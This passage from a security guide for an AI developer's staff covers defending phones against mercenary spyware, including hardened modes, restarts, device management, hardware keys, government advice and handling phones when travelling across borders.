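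Outside researchers have since found ways around it. In May 2026, an exploit by Calif started from an ordinary user account and took full control of a Mac with the M5 chip, which has the same protection. It used two flaws in the code that connects a Mac to network drives, which Calif reports Apple fixed in macOS 26.6. On a phone, a spyware operator would first have to get code running, so an exploit like this would be only the last part of the attack. Calif's AirDrop attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in November is more worrying because it started from a file and got past the protection on a phone.

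The protection is still useful despite these results. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, a blog post about the Mac attack, quotes a commentator called ironPeak, who still considered it "a real improvement". Attackers have to spend more if they must find a rare kind of flaw or add another exploit to the chain, even if AI reduces the extra expense. The protection covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes, but other companies have to adopt it for their own apps, so it may do less for someone who mostly receives files in a third-party messaging app.

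Apple criticizes Android's version of memory tagging for being optional and less closely tied to the operating system. Apple is a competitor, but it cites independent research, TikTag and StickyTags, that supports part of the criticism. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early. On Google's Pixel phones, this early work can reveal memory tags, which attackers can use to get past the protection in Chrome and the kernel.

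Some security specialists prefer GrapheneOS, a free, hardened version of Android for Pixel phones. It uses memory tagging more widely than ordinary Android and gives the owner more control over what each app can access. Installing it erases the phone's data, and some banking and work apps do not run on it. It suits a technically confident employee who wants an Android phone, but most people would get more from keeping a standard phone up to date.

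A company with a limited budget should first replace phones that no longer get updates, whichever tier their owners are in. It should then offer an iPhone 17 or later to people in the top tier. Employees in the middle tier whose phones still have years of support left can wait until they would normally replace them.

### Restarting the phone

A restart removes spyware that lacks persistence. If such spyware infects a phone at a random time and the operator never reinfects it, the infection lasts half a day on average when the owner restarts the phone daily, three and a half days when they restart it weekly, and about 15 days when they restart it only for monthly updates.

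The operator can attack again after a restart, as attackers may have done repeatedly in Operation Triangulation. But frequent restarts mean the operator needs more attempts to keep access, and each one could fail and leave a crash log. Each attempt may also use up part of what the customer has paid for. If each reinfection counted toward the 100 infections in the leaked Intellexa proposal, an operator reinfecting one phone every day would run out after 100 days. With a one-click attack, the target would also have to fall for a new lure each time.

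A restart cannot protect data that has already left the phone. An agent like DarkSword's GHOSTBLADE, which copies data and then stops, would probably have finished long before an evening restart. Restarting is more useful against spyware that stays on the phone to record conversations or collect new messages.

Spyware can also fake a restart, as Jamf demonstrated with its false Lockdown Mode. A forced restart with the phone's physical buttons should be harder to fake than one from an on-screen menu. To force a restart on a recent iPhone, the owner quickly presses volume up, then volume down, then holds the side button until the Apple logo appears.

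A restart can destroy evidence, because some traces of spyware exist only while the spyware is running. Anyone who has just received a threat notification should ask an expert before restarting. Routine restarts carry the same risk on a smaller scale, since they may remove spyware that an examination would have found. But few personal phones are examined regularly, so most employees are better off restarting routinely to cut short any infection. A restart at bedtime, when the phone goes on the charger, is easy to remember.

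### Deleting apps and turning off services

Deleting an app removes code that an attacker could send data to. This helps most with apps that let strangers send messages, files or calls, such as an old messaging app or a game with a chat function. Free apps full of ads are the next priority, because criminals have used malicious ads to attack vulnerable iPhones. Deleting an app that never goes online, such as a calculator, makes little difference.

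Some code, such as the HomeKit software that Pegasus attacked in 2022, can't be deleted from the phone. A person in the top tier who mostly uses other messaging apps could therefore turn off iMessage and FaceTime in the settings. This closes the route that Pegasus used in Serbia, but it may turn conversations with other iPhone users into ordinary text messages, which a phone company can read. Most people would do better to keep iMessage and use Lockdown Mode to block its riskier attachments.

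WhatsApp has offered its own hardened mode, Strict Account Settings, since early 2026. It blocks attachments and media from people who aren't in the owner's contacts, turns off link previews and silences calls from unknown numbers. It also limits who can add the owner to groups, where strangers could otherwise reach them, and turns on two-step verification, which makes the account harder to steal. The owner can turn the mode on under Settings > Privacy > Advanced.

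Blocking strangers' attachments is probably the most valuable part. If the attackers who exploited the CoreGraphics flaw did send their PDF through WhatsApp, this setting might have stopped it. Silencing a call is less certain to help, because the phone may still process some of the caller's data. The setting also can't do much if the attacker has taken over a friend's account. There is no well-known case of it stopping spyware, but few people need files from strangers on their personal phone, so anyone in the top or middle tier who uses WhatsApp should turn it on.

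Finally, an employee can make their phone harder to find. Many attacks start with a phone number or an email address, so the number printed on a conference badge or in an email signature shouldn't be the one linked to iMessage, WhatsApp or Signal. A cheap second phone can take public calls. The employee should also remove their work email address from the addresses where iMessage can reach them. These steps won't stop a determined government, which may get the private number from a phone company, a leaked database or a colleague's infected phone.

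## Keeping work off a personal phone, or contained on it

Updates, restarts and hardened modes make a phone harder to infect. If an attack succeeds anyway, the company's losses depend largely on how much work is on the phone, which the company and its staff can decide in advance. An employee can keep all work off a personal phone, carry a second phone that the employer owns, keep work in a separate area of the personal phone, or put the whole phone under device management. Device management software lets an employer set rules on a phone, check its state or erase work data.

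Keeping work off a personal phone is the only reliable way to stop spyware on it from reading the company's messages and files, whether or not the employee has a second phone. A separate work area on the phone prevents many ordinary leaks. If the company fully manages a personal phone, the employee loses a good deal of privacy for little added protection against spyware.

### What the employer can see, require and erase

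On Android, the separate area is a work profile, which holds work apps and data under the employer's control. Apple's closest equivalent is User Enrollment, designed for phones that employees own. The employee signs in to a work Apple Account alongside the personal one, and the iPhone keeps the work data in a separately encrypted part of its storage. The table draws mainly on Google's *What policies is my organization enforcing on my device?* and Apple's *Managing Devices and Corporate Data* (2022).

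| Arrangement | Employer can see | Employer can require | Employer can erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work on the personal phone | Nothing | Nothing on the phone, but it can refuse the phone access to work accounts | Nothing |
| Second phone that the employer owns | All installed apps; on a fully managed Android phone, the data too | Almost any setting, including updates and a complex passcode | Everything |
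| Android work profile | Model, serial number, phone number, carrier and software version; work apps, with their network activity and location | A minimum passcode; limits on sharing from work apps | The work profile |
| Apple User Enrollment | Software version and security settings; work apps | A simple passcode; limits on sharing from work apps | Work apps and data |
| Full management of the personal phone | All installed apps; on Android, the data too | Many settings across the whole phone | Everything |

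Full management works differently on Android and iPhone. On a fully managed Android phone, the employer can view and manage apps and data throughout the device, according to Google's *What is Android Device Policy?*. The owner generally has to erase the phone before setting it up this way, so few people would accept it on a phone they already use. Full management of an iPhone uses Device Enrollment, which Apple lists as a method for organization-owned phones. The employer can then list every app and erase the whole phone, but Apple's system doesn't give it the owner's personal email, messages or browser history. The list of apps can still reveal private information, for example if it includes a dating app or one for managing an illness.

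A work profile shows the employer more about the phone itself than Apple's User Enrollment does. Google lists the phone number and serial number among the details exposed, whereas Jamf's *User Enrollment for BYOD* explains that User Enrollment hides unique device identifiers from the employer. What the employer sees also depends on the management product. Microsoft Intune, for example, shows only the last four digits of a personal phone's number.

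A spyware operator can start a zero-click attack with only a phone number, so a server that stores every researcher's private number is a target. Howell, Franklin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices in the Enterprise*, written for the US standards agency NIST, that a stolen administrator login can expose phone numbers, levels of access, and records of calls and texts. The thief could also weaken the settings on the phones the server manages.

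Howell and colleagues also describe a lighter option, in which the company manages only its own apps. The employee doesn't have to enroll the phone or install a profile, but the company can still restrict what those apps do and remove their data when the employee leaves.

The employer has the most control over a phone it owns. It can schedule updates, prevent the user from removing the management software and block personal apps. A phone used only for work has a smaller attack surface than one with personal apps, but people are more likely to leave it in a drawer. If the employer allows personal use, it should warn staff not to keep their only copies of family photos on the phone, because a remote wipe of a company-owned phone deletes personal data too (Google, 2022).

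### Why a work profile doesn't stop spyware

A work profile and User Enrollment depend on the phone's operating system to keep work and personal data apart. If a game on the personal side requests access to the owner's contacts, the system can share the personal address book and withhold the work one. On an iPhone, the employer can stop people from opening work documents in personal apps, pasting work text into them or storing work data in a personal iCloud account, according to Apple's *Device management service User Enrollment information*. These rules protect against rogue apps and careless sharing, which are far more common than mercenary spyware.

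An exploit chain that takes over the operating system also takes over the software that enforces these rules. Encrypting the work data separately doesn't protect it, because spyware with full control can read a work email once the phone displays it, just as it can read an encrypted chat. A ban on screenshots doesn't help either, because the operating system also enforces that rule, and does so on ordinary apps.

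Neither arrangement makes the phone harder to infect. Work chat and email apps even add slightly to its attack surface.

Remote erasure is useful when an employee leaves the company or loses a phone, but it can't recover anything spyware has already copied. Howell and colleagues call it "fundamentally unreliable" on its own, because an attacker may read the data before the erase command arrives or switch the phone off so the command never arrives.

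Keeping less work on the phone is more useful. A company can have staff open work in an app that only displays a session running on the company's servers, which Howell and colleagues call virtual mobile infrastructure. Spyware could still record the screen or misuse the open session, but it wouldn't find years of chat history in the phone's storage. However, employees can't work this way without a connection. A cheaper step is to limit how many old messages the company's chat app keeps on the phone.

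### What a second phone can't prevent

Access Now, a digital rights group with a helpline for activists and journalists, recommends separate devices for work and personal life. Spyware on the personal phone then has no work messages to read or work accounts to use.

But the personal phone usually goes wherever its owner goes. Its microphone can pick up the owner's half of a call on the work phone, or the whole conversation if the call is on speaker. Its location shows which offices and homes the owner visits, and also who was there at the same time if the operator has infected a colleague's phone too.

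For the most sensitive conversations, people should leave both their personal and work phones outside the room, since either may be infected. Airplane mode is a weaker precaution, because spyware could record while the phone is offline and send the recording later.

Two phones also stop being separate if they share accounts. Signing in to the same personal Apple Account on both phones can copy messages, photos and saved passwords between them. The work phone therefore needs its own account and number, and the employee should give that number only to colleagues.

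### Setting up device management with Lockdown Mode

While Lockdown Mode is on, nobody can install a new configuration profile on the iPhone or enroll it in device management, including through User Enrollment. Apple blocks both to keep attackers from installing malicious profiles. If the employee enrolled the phone before turning the mode on, though, it stays managed, and administrators can still add and remove profiles.

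The order of setup is therefore important:

1. If Lockdown Mode is already on, turn it off, which restarts the phone.
2. Install the latest software, then enroll under Settings > General > VPN & Device Management > Sign in to Work or School Account.
3. Check that the work apps have arrived and that any VPN connects.
4. Turn on Lockdown Mode and let the phone restart.

It is best to enroll a phone in device management at home or in the office. Apple's *Intro to device management* says that Stolen Device Protection, a setting that protects against thieves who know the passcode, delays enrollment by an hour if the phone is somewhere unfamiliar.

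An employee who accidentally removes their phone from management has to repeat all four steps. If the company switches to another management provider and staff have to enroll again, everyone in Lockdown Mode has to repeat them too, because a phone can be enrolled with only one provider at a time. A company that plans to switch should do so before a big push to get staff into Lockdown Mode.

An attacker could exploit this procedure by posing as the IT department and asking an employee to turn off Lockdown Mode and install a "new work profile". Howell and colleagues warn that malicious profiles can arrive by email or text and give an attacker privileged access to the phone. The company should tell staff that it will make such requests only in person or through a channel they can check.

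Device management can't turn on Lockdown Mode remotely either. According to Kandji, which makes management software for Apple devices, someone has to have the phone in hand. If the employer owns the phone, the simplest solution is for the IT team to enroll it and then turn on Lockdown Mode before giving it to the employee.

If someone's phone is already in Lockdown Mode and they want one or two work apps, managing only those apps should avoid the conflict, because it needs neither a profile nor enrollment. Work profiles are not listed among the things Android's Advanced Protection blocks. It does block apps from unknown sources, so a company with its own Android app should distribute it through Google Play.

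### Signing in without relying on the phone

Sign-in needs a separate decision, because many people who have no work apps on their phone still use it to approve logins.

Codes from an authenticator app are especially easy to misuse after an infection. The app and the company's server share a secret, which both combine with the current time to calculate the same short code every 30 seconds. If spyware copies the secret once, the attacker can calculate valid codes until the company replaces the secret, even if a restart has since removed the spyware. Codes sent by text message don't have this weakness, but spyware can read each one as it arrives.

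When a login requires approval on the victim's phone, the attacker enters a stolen password on their own computer and then uses the spyware to approve the login. Some companies also make the user type a number from the login screen into the phone. This stops people from approving a stranger's login out of habit, but not an attacker with full control of the phone, who can read the number on their own screen and enter it through the spyware.

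A hardware security key is a device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly when held against a phone. When an employee registers it with a website, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. At each login, the website sends a random challenge and the browser adds the website's address. Once the owner touches the device, it signs the result with the private key. The private key never leaves the device, so spyware on a phone can't copy it. A fake login page also fails, because the signature covers the fake page's address and the real website rejects it.

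Passkeys use the same method, but phones often store them and copy them between the owner's devices. They protect against fake login pages as well as hardware keys do, but spyware on the phone may still be able to use them. A separate hardware key is safer for people in the top and middle tiers.

A hardware key adds little protection if the account still accepts a text message as a backup, since an attacker will use that instead. The company should give each person two keys, one to carry and one to keep somewhere safe, and then turn off phone-based sign-in and account recovery.

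Even the best key protects only the sign-in. If somebody signs in to a work account on an infected phone, the spyware can copy the cookie or similar token that keeps the session open, or its operator can read and send messages through the phone itself. In both cases, the website receives requests from a valid session.

Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token is useful. Suppose spyware copies a token at a random point in a session and a restart then removes the spyware. On average, the token works for another 15 days if sessions last 30 days, and for another 6 hours if they last 12 hours. But while the spyware remains on the phone, it can copy a new token after each login.

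Some systems tie a session to the device's own hardware, so a copied token won't work on another device. This forces the attacker to work through the phone, which is slower and easier to interrupt. For the systems that matter most, such as those holding model weights, the company should refuse sessions from phones and require staff to touch their security key again, on a work computer, before any risky action. If it suspects an infection, it should change the person's password and end all their sessions, because a new password alone may leave existing sessions open.

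### The cases for and against management

The employer's main argument is that it can't protect its data on a phone it knows nothing about. Howell and colleagues advise organizations to treat every phone as untrusted unless they have secured it and continue to monitor it. Without management, an AI developer can't tell whether a phone holding months of its internal chat is running software that Coruna or DarkSword can attack. It also has no reliable way to remove the chat after the employee leaves.

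Employees have good reasons to object to their employer managing their personal phones. *Mobile Device Security* (Boeckl, Grayson and colleagues, 2023), another NIST guide, points out that management lets the employer observe and control those phones in ways it otherwise couldn't. SimpleMDM, which sells management software, acknowledges that it is hard to persuade people to let an employer see which apps they have installed. Some employees also worry that an administrator could erase their photos by mistake. Some staff at an AI developer have relatives living under governments that use spyware, and may not want their phone number in another database.

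The companies' documentation addresses some of these fears. Microsoft, for example, tells employees that their organization can never see their text messages, photos, contacts or browsing history through Intune. But few people read such lists, and those who do still have to trust that the employer has chosen the method it described. Employees with iPhones can check part of this in the settings, which show what the employer manages.

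Figures on how many people refuse to have their phones managed are a weak guide. Google's *Work profile* quotes an analyst at IDC, a market research firm, who linked privacy concerns to the 38% of company-owned devices that went unmanaged. The figure dates from around 2020, when Android 11 was released, and comes from a company promoting a privacy feature. It also excludes phones that people bought themselves, and they may object even more strongly to having those managed. An AI developer would learn more from an anonymous survey of its own staff.

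Full management mainly adds a list of personal apps, more control over settings and the ability to erase the whole phone. None of these would reveal spyware that runs inside the operating system, because such spyware doesn't appear in a list of installed apps. The most useful check against spyware is whether the phone has the latest software, and a work profile or User Enrollment already lets the employer check this. The company can then refuse work access to an outdated phone without touching the rest of it. This narrows the disagreement, since the employer has a good case for some control over any phone with work on it but a poor one for full management of a phone it doesn't own.

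### Legal limits in California and the EU

Many AI developers are based in California, where section 2802 of the Labor Code requires employers to repay necessary work expenses. In *Cochran v. Schwan's Home Service* (2014), a state appeals court ruled that if employees have to make work calls on their personal phones, the employer owes them a reasonable share of the bill, even if the calls cost them nothing extra. An employee could make a similar argument about a required work app or login prompt. Paying a modest monthly allowance, or issuing hardware keys and work phones, avoids much of the problem.

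The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees' data since January 2023. It requires larger businesses to tell staff what personal information they collect and why, and to respond when staff ask to see or delete it. An employer that adopts device management therefore has to describe it in its privacy notice.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect no more than it needs. An employee's consent is rarely a sound basis, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. Instead, the employer usually has to show that it has a legitimate need and that no less intrusive method would meet it. Full management of a personal phone is therefore hard to justify when a work profile is available. The employer may also have to formally assess the privacy risks first.

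National law can add further requirements. In Germany, for example, a company with a works council (an elected body that represents employees) needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. The EU has no general rule on whether employers must pay for work use of a personal phone, so that depends on national law and the employment contract.

Erasing a personal phone is risky anywhere. Howell and colleagues warn that an employer can get into legal trouble for wiping data it doesn't own. They also say the Privacy Act of 1974 lets employers collect data if they give notice, but that law governs US federal agencies, so a private company shouldn't rely on it.

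### A choice for each tier

The executive, the researcher and the recruiter who served as examples of the three staff tiers need different arrangements.

| | Work on the personal phone | Second phone | Sign-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive (top tier) | None | Yes, in Lockdown Mode | Hardware keys only |
| Researcher (middle tier) | None by default | Yes, if the researcher needs to be reachable | Hardware keys only |
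| Recruiter (bottom tier) | Email, calendar and chat in a work profile or User Enrollment | No | Hardware keys if possible, otherwise passkeys |

An attacker would most like to infect the executive's phone, and the executive probably can't avoid working from a phone. A second phone for work keeps board papers and work messages off the personal phone, whose number hundreds of people may have. The executive's assistant is in the same tier and should also have a second phone.

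The researcher may not need work apps on a phone at all. Many researchers can do without company chat in the evening if their managers agree that nobody expects a reply. Someone who has to respond when a training run fails does need a phone, and the company should supply it. If the researcher refuses to carry two phones, an acceptable compromise is User Enrollment or a work profile on the personal phone, with only a calendar and an on-call alert app. Discussions of training methods should stay off the personal phone. Before a conference abroad, when the researcher moves into the top tier, the calendar and alert app should be removed too.

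The recruiter exchanges messages with candidates all day, so a ban on phone use would be hard to follow. A work profile keeps candidates' details away from personal apps, and the company can delete them when the recruiter leaves. Spyware could still read those details, but the company accepts that risk because an attacker is less likely to target a recruiter. It can reduce the damage by keeping salary offers and staff records off the phone.

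The cost is modest for a company of this kind. Suppose it has 1,000 employees, with 50 in the top tier and 250 in the middle. A $1,000 phone that lasts three years, with a $40 monthly plan, costs about $813 a year. Phones would cost about $41,000 a year for the top tier, or $244,000 for both tiers. Two $50 security keys for every employee would cost $100,000 once. The inconvenience of carrying a second phone is a bigger drawback than the expense, and it is also the most likely reason for the policy to fail.

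### Signs that a policy is failing

People who find the official tools too awkward will work around them. Howell and colleagues give examples of this "shadow IT", such as sending work documents to a personal email account or photographing a whiteboard with a personal phone. The common causes they mention are tools that get in the way and monitoring that seems to invade people's privacy, and a strict phone policy can easily create both.

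At an AI developer, the most worrying sign is work moving to private groups on Signal or WhatsApp. The messages end up on personal phones, where spyware can read them and the company can't delete them, though staff may think they are being careful by using these apps. The security team can't see such groups and shouldn't try to, so it has to look for indirect evidence, such as people repeatedly referring to decisions that don't appear in the official chat.

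Other signs are easier to measure. The company can count how many of its second phones haven't connected for a week, how many employees have removed their phones from management, and how often people ask for exceptions to the sign-in rules. If 30 of the 50 top-tier phones are unused, the executives are almost certainly working on their personal phones.

Punishing employees for doing work on their personal phones mostly teaches them to hide it. It is more useful to ask what they were trying to do, which is often something simple, such as reaching a colleague late at night or sending a photo from a meeting. The company can then add that function to the work phone or approve a safer way to do it. An employee who isn't afraid to admit to a private work chat is also more likely to tell the security team about it when a threat notification arrives, which is when the team will need to know.

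## Following government guidance, at home and when travelling

Government agencies publish free advice for people whom foreign states might target, and most of it applies to personal phones. An AI developer can't rely on one agency's advice alone, because each agency wrote with particular attacks in mind, and mercenary spyware was often not the main one. The advice also includes little about what to do when someone else has the phone, which can easily happen at a border.

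### Why the US guidance starts with encryption

CISA published its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) in response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers who had broken into American phone companies. MeriTalk's *CISA unveils guidance to protect senior feds against Salt Typhoon* names AT&T, Verizon and Lumen among as many as eight victims, and reports that the hackers were still in some of the networks in December 2024. They stole customers' call records and obtained the private communications of a small number of people. According to CyberScoop, they targeted Donald Trump's phone and officials from both 2024 presidential campaigns.

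The hackers could do all this without infecting a phone. A phone company can listen to ordinary calls and read ordinary text messages as they pass through its equipment, so an intruder in its network can too. End-to-end encryption prevents this, which is why CISA puts apps such as Signal first on its list. Encryption doesn't help against spyware on the phone itself.

Two more of CISA's measures protect against weaknesses at phone companies. People should stop receiving login codes by text message, because an intruder in the network can read those too. They should also set a PIN on their phone company account to make SIM swapping harder. In a SIM swap, a thief persuades the company to move a customer's number to the thief's own SIM card, and then receives the customer's calls and codes.

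Regular updates, a recent phone and, on iPhones, Lockdown Mode help most against spyware, but they come further down in CISA's guidance. CISA suggests checking for updates weekly, which is too slow for anyone aiming to install them within two days.

CISA updated the guidance on November 24, 2025. According to Captain Compliance's *CISA's Fresh Mobile Security Playbook*, the new version also covers military officials and adds advice on messaging apps, such as checking regularly for unfamiliar linked devices and confirming group invitations through another channel. The same day, CISA issued an alert about spyware aimed at users of messaging apps. The methods described in the alert include zero-click attacks, according to National Law Review, and its examples include NSO's attacks on WhatsApp users, according to SecurityWeek. CISA has therefore acknowledged mercenary spyware as a threat to the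 people it advises, but judging by the list in Red Hot Cyber's *CISA Warns of Spyware Attacks on Mobile Messaging Apps*, its eight general measures are the same as in 2024. In June 2026, the FBI and CISA were still referring the public to this guidance.

The new advice on messaging apps mostly concerns stolen accounts, which people can easily mistake for spyware. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) describes a phishing campaign that took over thousands of accounts without breaking the apps or their encryption. An employee who finds a stranger's device linked to their Signal account should remove it in the app's settings, but the linked device doesn't necessarily mean their phone is infected.

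### Where the agencies disagree

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), New Zealand's agency of the same name and the US National Security Agency (NSA) have also published short lists of advice. In the table, the UK column combines NCSC's *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024) with its alert on messaging apps (2026). The New Zealand column combines NCSC New Zealand's *Checklist for high-profile individuals* with its longer *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals*. The NSA's list dates from 2020, before either hardened mode existed.

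| Measure | CISA | UK NCSC | NSA | NCSC New Zealand | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened mode | Lockdown Mode | Lockdown Mode | Not covered | Lockdown Mode | Spyware |
| Encrypted messaging | Use only encrypted apps | Nothing sensitive on messaging apps; employer's services for work | No sensitive conversations on personal phones | Not covered | Interception in the phone network |
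| Restarts | Not covered | Not covered | Weekly | Daily | Spyware without persistence |
| VPNs | No personal VPN; an employer's is fine | Not covered | Not covered | Use one | Snooping on the local network |
| Carrier PIN | Set one | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | SIM swapping |
| Text message codes | Stop using them | Use an authentication app | Not covered | Use security keys or passkeys instead | Interception and phishing |

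None of these lists includes Android's Advanced Protection mode, and most predate it. Android owners who follow only the official advice therefore miss Android's closest equivalent to Lockdown Mode.

The sharpest disagreement is about VPNs. CISA argues that a personal VPN only moves the risk from the internet provider to the VPN company, whose security may be worse, and often adds to the attack surface. New Zealand's checklist recommends a VPN for privacy and security without mentioning this drawback. Both can be right, depending on which network the phone's owner has more reason to distrust. At home in California, a VPN does little against spyware. In a country where the government can make an internet provider redirect someone's browser to an exploit, a VPN that sends the traffic abroad prevents this. Staff who need a VPN for travel should use their employer's, which is consistent with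 both agencies' advice.

CISA's messaging advice addresses intruders in the phone network, whereas the UK alert concerns Russian hackers who trick people into giving up their accounts. Encryption doesn't stop a hacker who has joined the group chat, so an AI developer's staff can follow both agencies' advice by keeping sensitive work on the company's own services and using an encrypted app for everything else. The UK alert also suggests using disappearing messages on personal accounts, which leaves spyware less to steal. If the messages concern work, staff should ask the company's lawyers first, since the company may have a legal duty to keep them.

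Restarting a phone daily is the better choice because it cuts off an infection sooner. Neither the NSA nor New Zealand's agency gives detailed reasons for its advice on how often to restart. The NSA says only that restarting sometimes works against zero-click attacks.

The lists can also lag behind new kinds of attack. *Senators say targeted ads are a security risk* (Starks, 2026) reported that Citizen Lab had linked an advertising company, Discover-Tech, to mercenary spyware. US senators renewed their calls to ban targeted ads on government devices, while Google and an advertising industry group defended how they vet advertisers. CISA's 2024 guidance doesn't mention blocking ads. An ad blocker is a reasonable addition for staff in the top tier, as long as it comes from a well-known developer, because a malicious blocker could spy on their browsing.

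### Who can get more than advice

The UK goes further than most countries by offering some people a technical service. The Record's *GCHQ to protect UK election candidates’ phones from cyberattacks* describes Personal Internet Protection, which the NCSC launched in 2024. Before a phone contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address on a DNS server, which works like a directory. When the service is on, these lookups go to a server that blocks those for sites the NCSC considers malicious. The blocklist is based partly on intelligence available only to the UK's security agencies.

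This service can stop spyware from sending stolen data to its operator, but only if the NCSC already knows the web address the spyware uses. It does not remove the spyware, and a vendor can switch to a new address or have the spyware connect without a DNS lookup. Still, it is one of the few government services that act directly against spyware on a personal phone.

The NCSC listed people in politics, academia, journalism and law as eligible for the service, but not staff at technology companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Expands Election Cybersecurity to Safeguard Candidates and Officials* noted that it might not continue after the 2024 election. The NCSC's 2026 alert still mentions "Individual Cyber Defence services" and describes high-risk individuals more broadly, as people whose work or public status gives them access to sensitive information. Many AI researchers fit that description,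 so a developer with British staff should ask the NCSC whether they qualify. A researcher who also holds a university post may have a better chance.

The company itself probably can't sign up, because the equivalent service for organizations is open to the public sector and some social housing providers, according to NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence services*. The NCSC also shares its data on malicious sites with internet providers, which block those sites for ordinary customers, and New Zealand has a similar scheme called Malware Free Networks. An AI developer can also buy filtering from a private company or suggest Quad9, a free DNS service that blocks known malicious sites and is among those CISA recommends.

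New Zealand's guidance is the closest match for AI developers' staff. It covers academics and advisers in advanced research, as well as the boards of major listed companies, and is also open to anyone who fears a state might target them.

### When somebody else has the phone

Police and border agencies use extraction tools to copy data from phones in their possession. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, makes some of the best-known tools. An officer connects the phone to the tool by cable, and the tool exploits a flaw in the phone's software or tries to guess the passcode, then copies whatever it can read.

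How much a tool can read from a phone depends on whether anyone has unlocked the phone since it last started. The phone encrypts its storage with keys that depend partly on the passcode. Until the owner enters the passcode after a restart, the phone doesn't have most of those keys, so even a tool that takes over the operating system finds mostly scrambled data. After the first unlock, the phone keeps many of the keys in memory, even while locked, so that it can do things like show a caller's name. A tool that gets past the lock screen can then use those keys.

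The security of a restarted phone therefore depends on its passcode. Apple designs the iPhone to take about 80 milliseconds to test each passcode. The phone also limits the number of guesses, but extraction tools are designed to bypass this limit. If one does, it can test all million six-digit passcodes in about 22 hours. A random ten-digit passcode would take up to 25 years to guess.

Recent phones also restart themselves if nobody unlocks them for a long time. Apple added this to iPhones in late 2024, with a delay of three days, and Google introduced a similar feature for Android in 2025. GrapheneOS, the hardened version of Android, waits 18 hours by default and lets the owner choose a shorter time. An automatic restart helps if police keep a phone for weeks before examining it. It doesn't help at an airport, where officers may need the phone for less than an hour, so a traveler should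 turn the phone off before reaching the border.

Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian police and intelligence officers had unlocked activists' and journalists' Android phones with Cellebrite's extraction tools and then installed spyware called NoviSpy. Police stopped one of the journalists, Slaviša Milanov, in February 2024, supposedly for a drunk-driving test. By his account, he switched off his phone before handing it over, and nobody asked for his passcode. When he got it back, its Wi-Fi and mobile data were off, which made him suspicious. Amnesty found traces on the phone of Cellebrite's tool and NoviSpy, which can take screenshots and turn on the microphone or camera.

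Milanov's case shows that turning a phone off makes a break-in less likely but doesn't rule it out, especially on an inexpensive model like his. It also shows that an agency doesn't need a costly zero-click exploit if it can separate people from their phones for an hour.

In a second Serbian case, which Amnesty described in February 2025, Cellebrite's tool unlocked a student protester's phone by exploiting flaws in the software that handles USB accessories. Cellebrite then stopped some of its Serbian customers from using its products. Both hardened modes restrict wired connections while the phone is locked, which is meant to block this kind of attack.

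Keeping hold of a phone does not protect it from remote attacks, which have also continued in Serbia. Otto (2026) reported in *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* that researchers had found Pegasus being used against critics of the government. The confirmed and suspected targets included a university rector and a prosecutor.

### Deciding which phone to take

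The safest choice is to leave the personal phone at home and take a loan phone with very little on it. This is worth the trouble for anyone in the top tier, and for anyone visiting a country whose government is known to use spyware or search visitors' phones. The event matters too, because a famous one may interest many countries' intelligence services wherever it is held. The Government of Canada (2021) considers travel high-risk if the traveler is well known, particularly if they are going to a famous event such as the World Economic Forum.

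Other staff can take their own phones after signing out of work accounts and deleting chats they wouldn't want a border officer to read. Before deleting anything, they should back up the phone and leave the backup at home.

A loan phone should be a recent model with the latest software, a hardened mode turned on and a passcode of at least ten random digits. Like a second phone for work, it needs its own Apple or Google account. Linking the traveler's existing WhatsApp or Signal account may copy old messages onto the phone, so it is better to create a new account under the loan phone's number and give that number only to the few people who need it. The address book should contain only those people.

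Buying a local SIM card on arrival is cheap but may make the phone easier to attack, since Intellexa's basic package covered only SIM cards from the customer's own country. Roaming data also usually goes back through the home phone company before reaching the internet, which makes it harder for a local internet provider to tamper with.

The traveler should use the loan phone for a day or two before leaving. This usually reveals problems, such as a bank that sends its codes only to the phone that will be left at home. The company also needs enough loan phones for its busiest travel week, when a major machine learning conference may take dozens of researchers abroad at once.

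### At the border and after arrival

The traveler should turn the phone off before landing and leave it off until they are through the border. Whether they can refuse to unlock it depends on the country. The United States must still admit its own citizens if they refuse, but officers can keep the phone and may deny entry to a foreign visitor. In the UK, it can be a crime to withhold a passcode from officers using counterterrorism powers. Before the trip, the company's lawyers should explain the rules for each destination and tell staff exactly what they may hand over. Staff should not lie to officers. These decisions are much easier if the phone has almost nothing on it.

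If officers take the phone out of sight, its owner should assume that they have copied its contents and may have installed something. The owner should note how long the officers had the phone, leave it off after getting it back, and contact the security team from another device. Entering the passcode would unlock the encrypted data for any spyware on the phone, and might also reveal the passcode.

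Hotel staff can usually open a room safe, so it is better to carry the phone. Phones left unattended outside a sensitive meeting are also easy to tamper with, so the group can turn them off and have a colleague look after them.

NCSC New Zealand recommends that travelers charge their phones from a mains outlet or their own power bank instead of a public USB port. Another option is a USB data blocker, a small adapter that lets power through but not data. There is little public evidence that attackers infect phones through charging stations, but a power bank costs little compared with the trip. NCSC New Zealand also advises using mobile data instead of unsecured Wi-Fi in hotels, airports and cafés.

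### Coming home

The traveler should give the loan phone to the security team before connecting it to the office Wi-Fi or a work computer. The team should examine it for spyware before erasing it, because erasing would destroy any evidence. If nothing unusual happened on the trip and the team finds nothing, it can reset the phone and lend it to somebody else.

If officials took the phone away, made the traveler unlock it or gave it back with changed settings, the team should retire it even if the examination finds nothing. A reset removes most known spyware, but the team can't be sure what someone with the right tools did to the phone, and a new one costs less than a long investigation. Whatever the phone's condition, the traveler should use a different device to change any passwords they entered on it and end any sessions still open on it.

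After a routine trip with their personal phone, staff only need to install any waiting updates and restart it. If officials took the phone out of its owner's sight, the company should offer to replace it and have the old one examined. The owner can then set up the new phone from the backup they made before leaving.

### A researcher's trip to Belgrade

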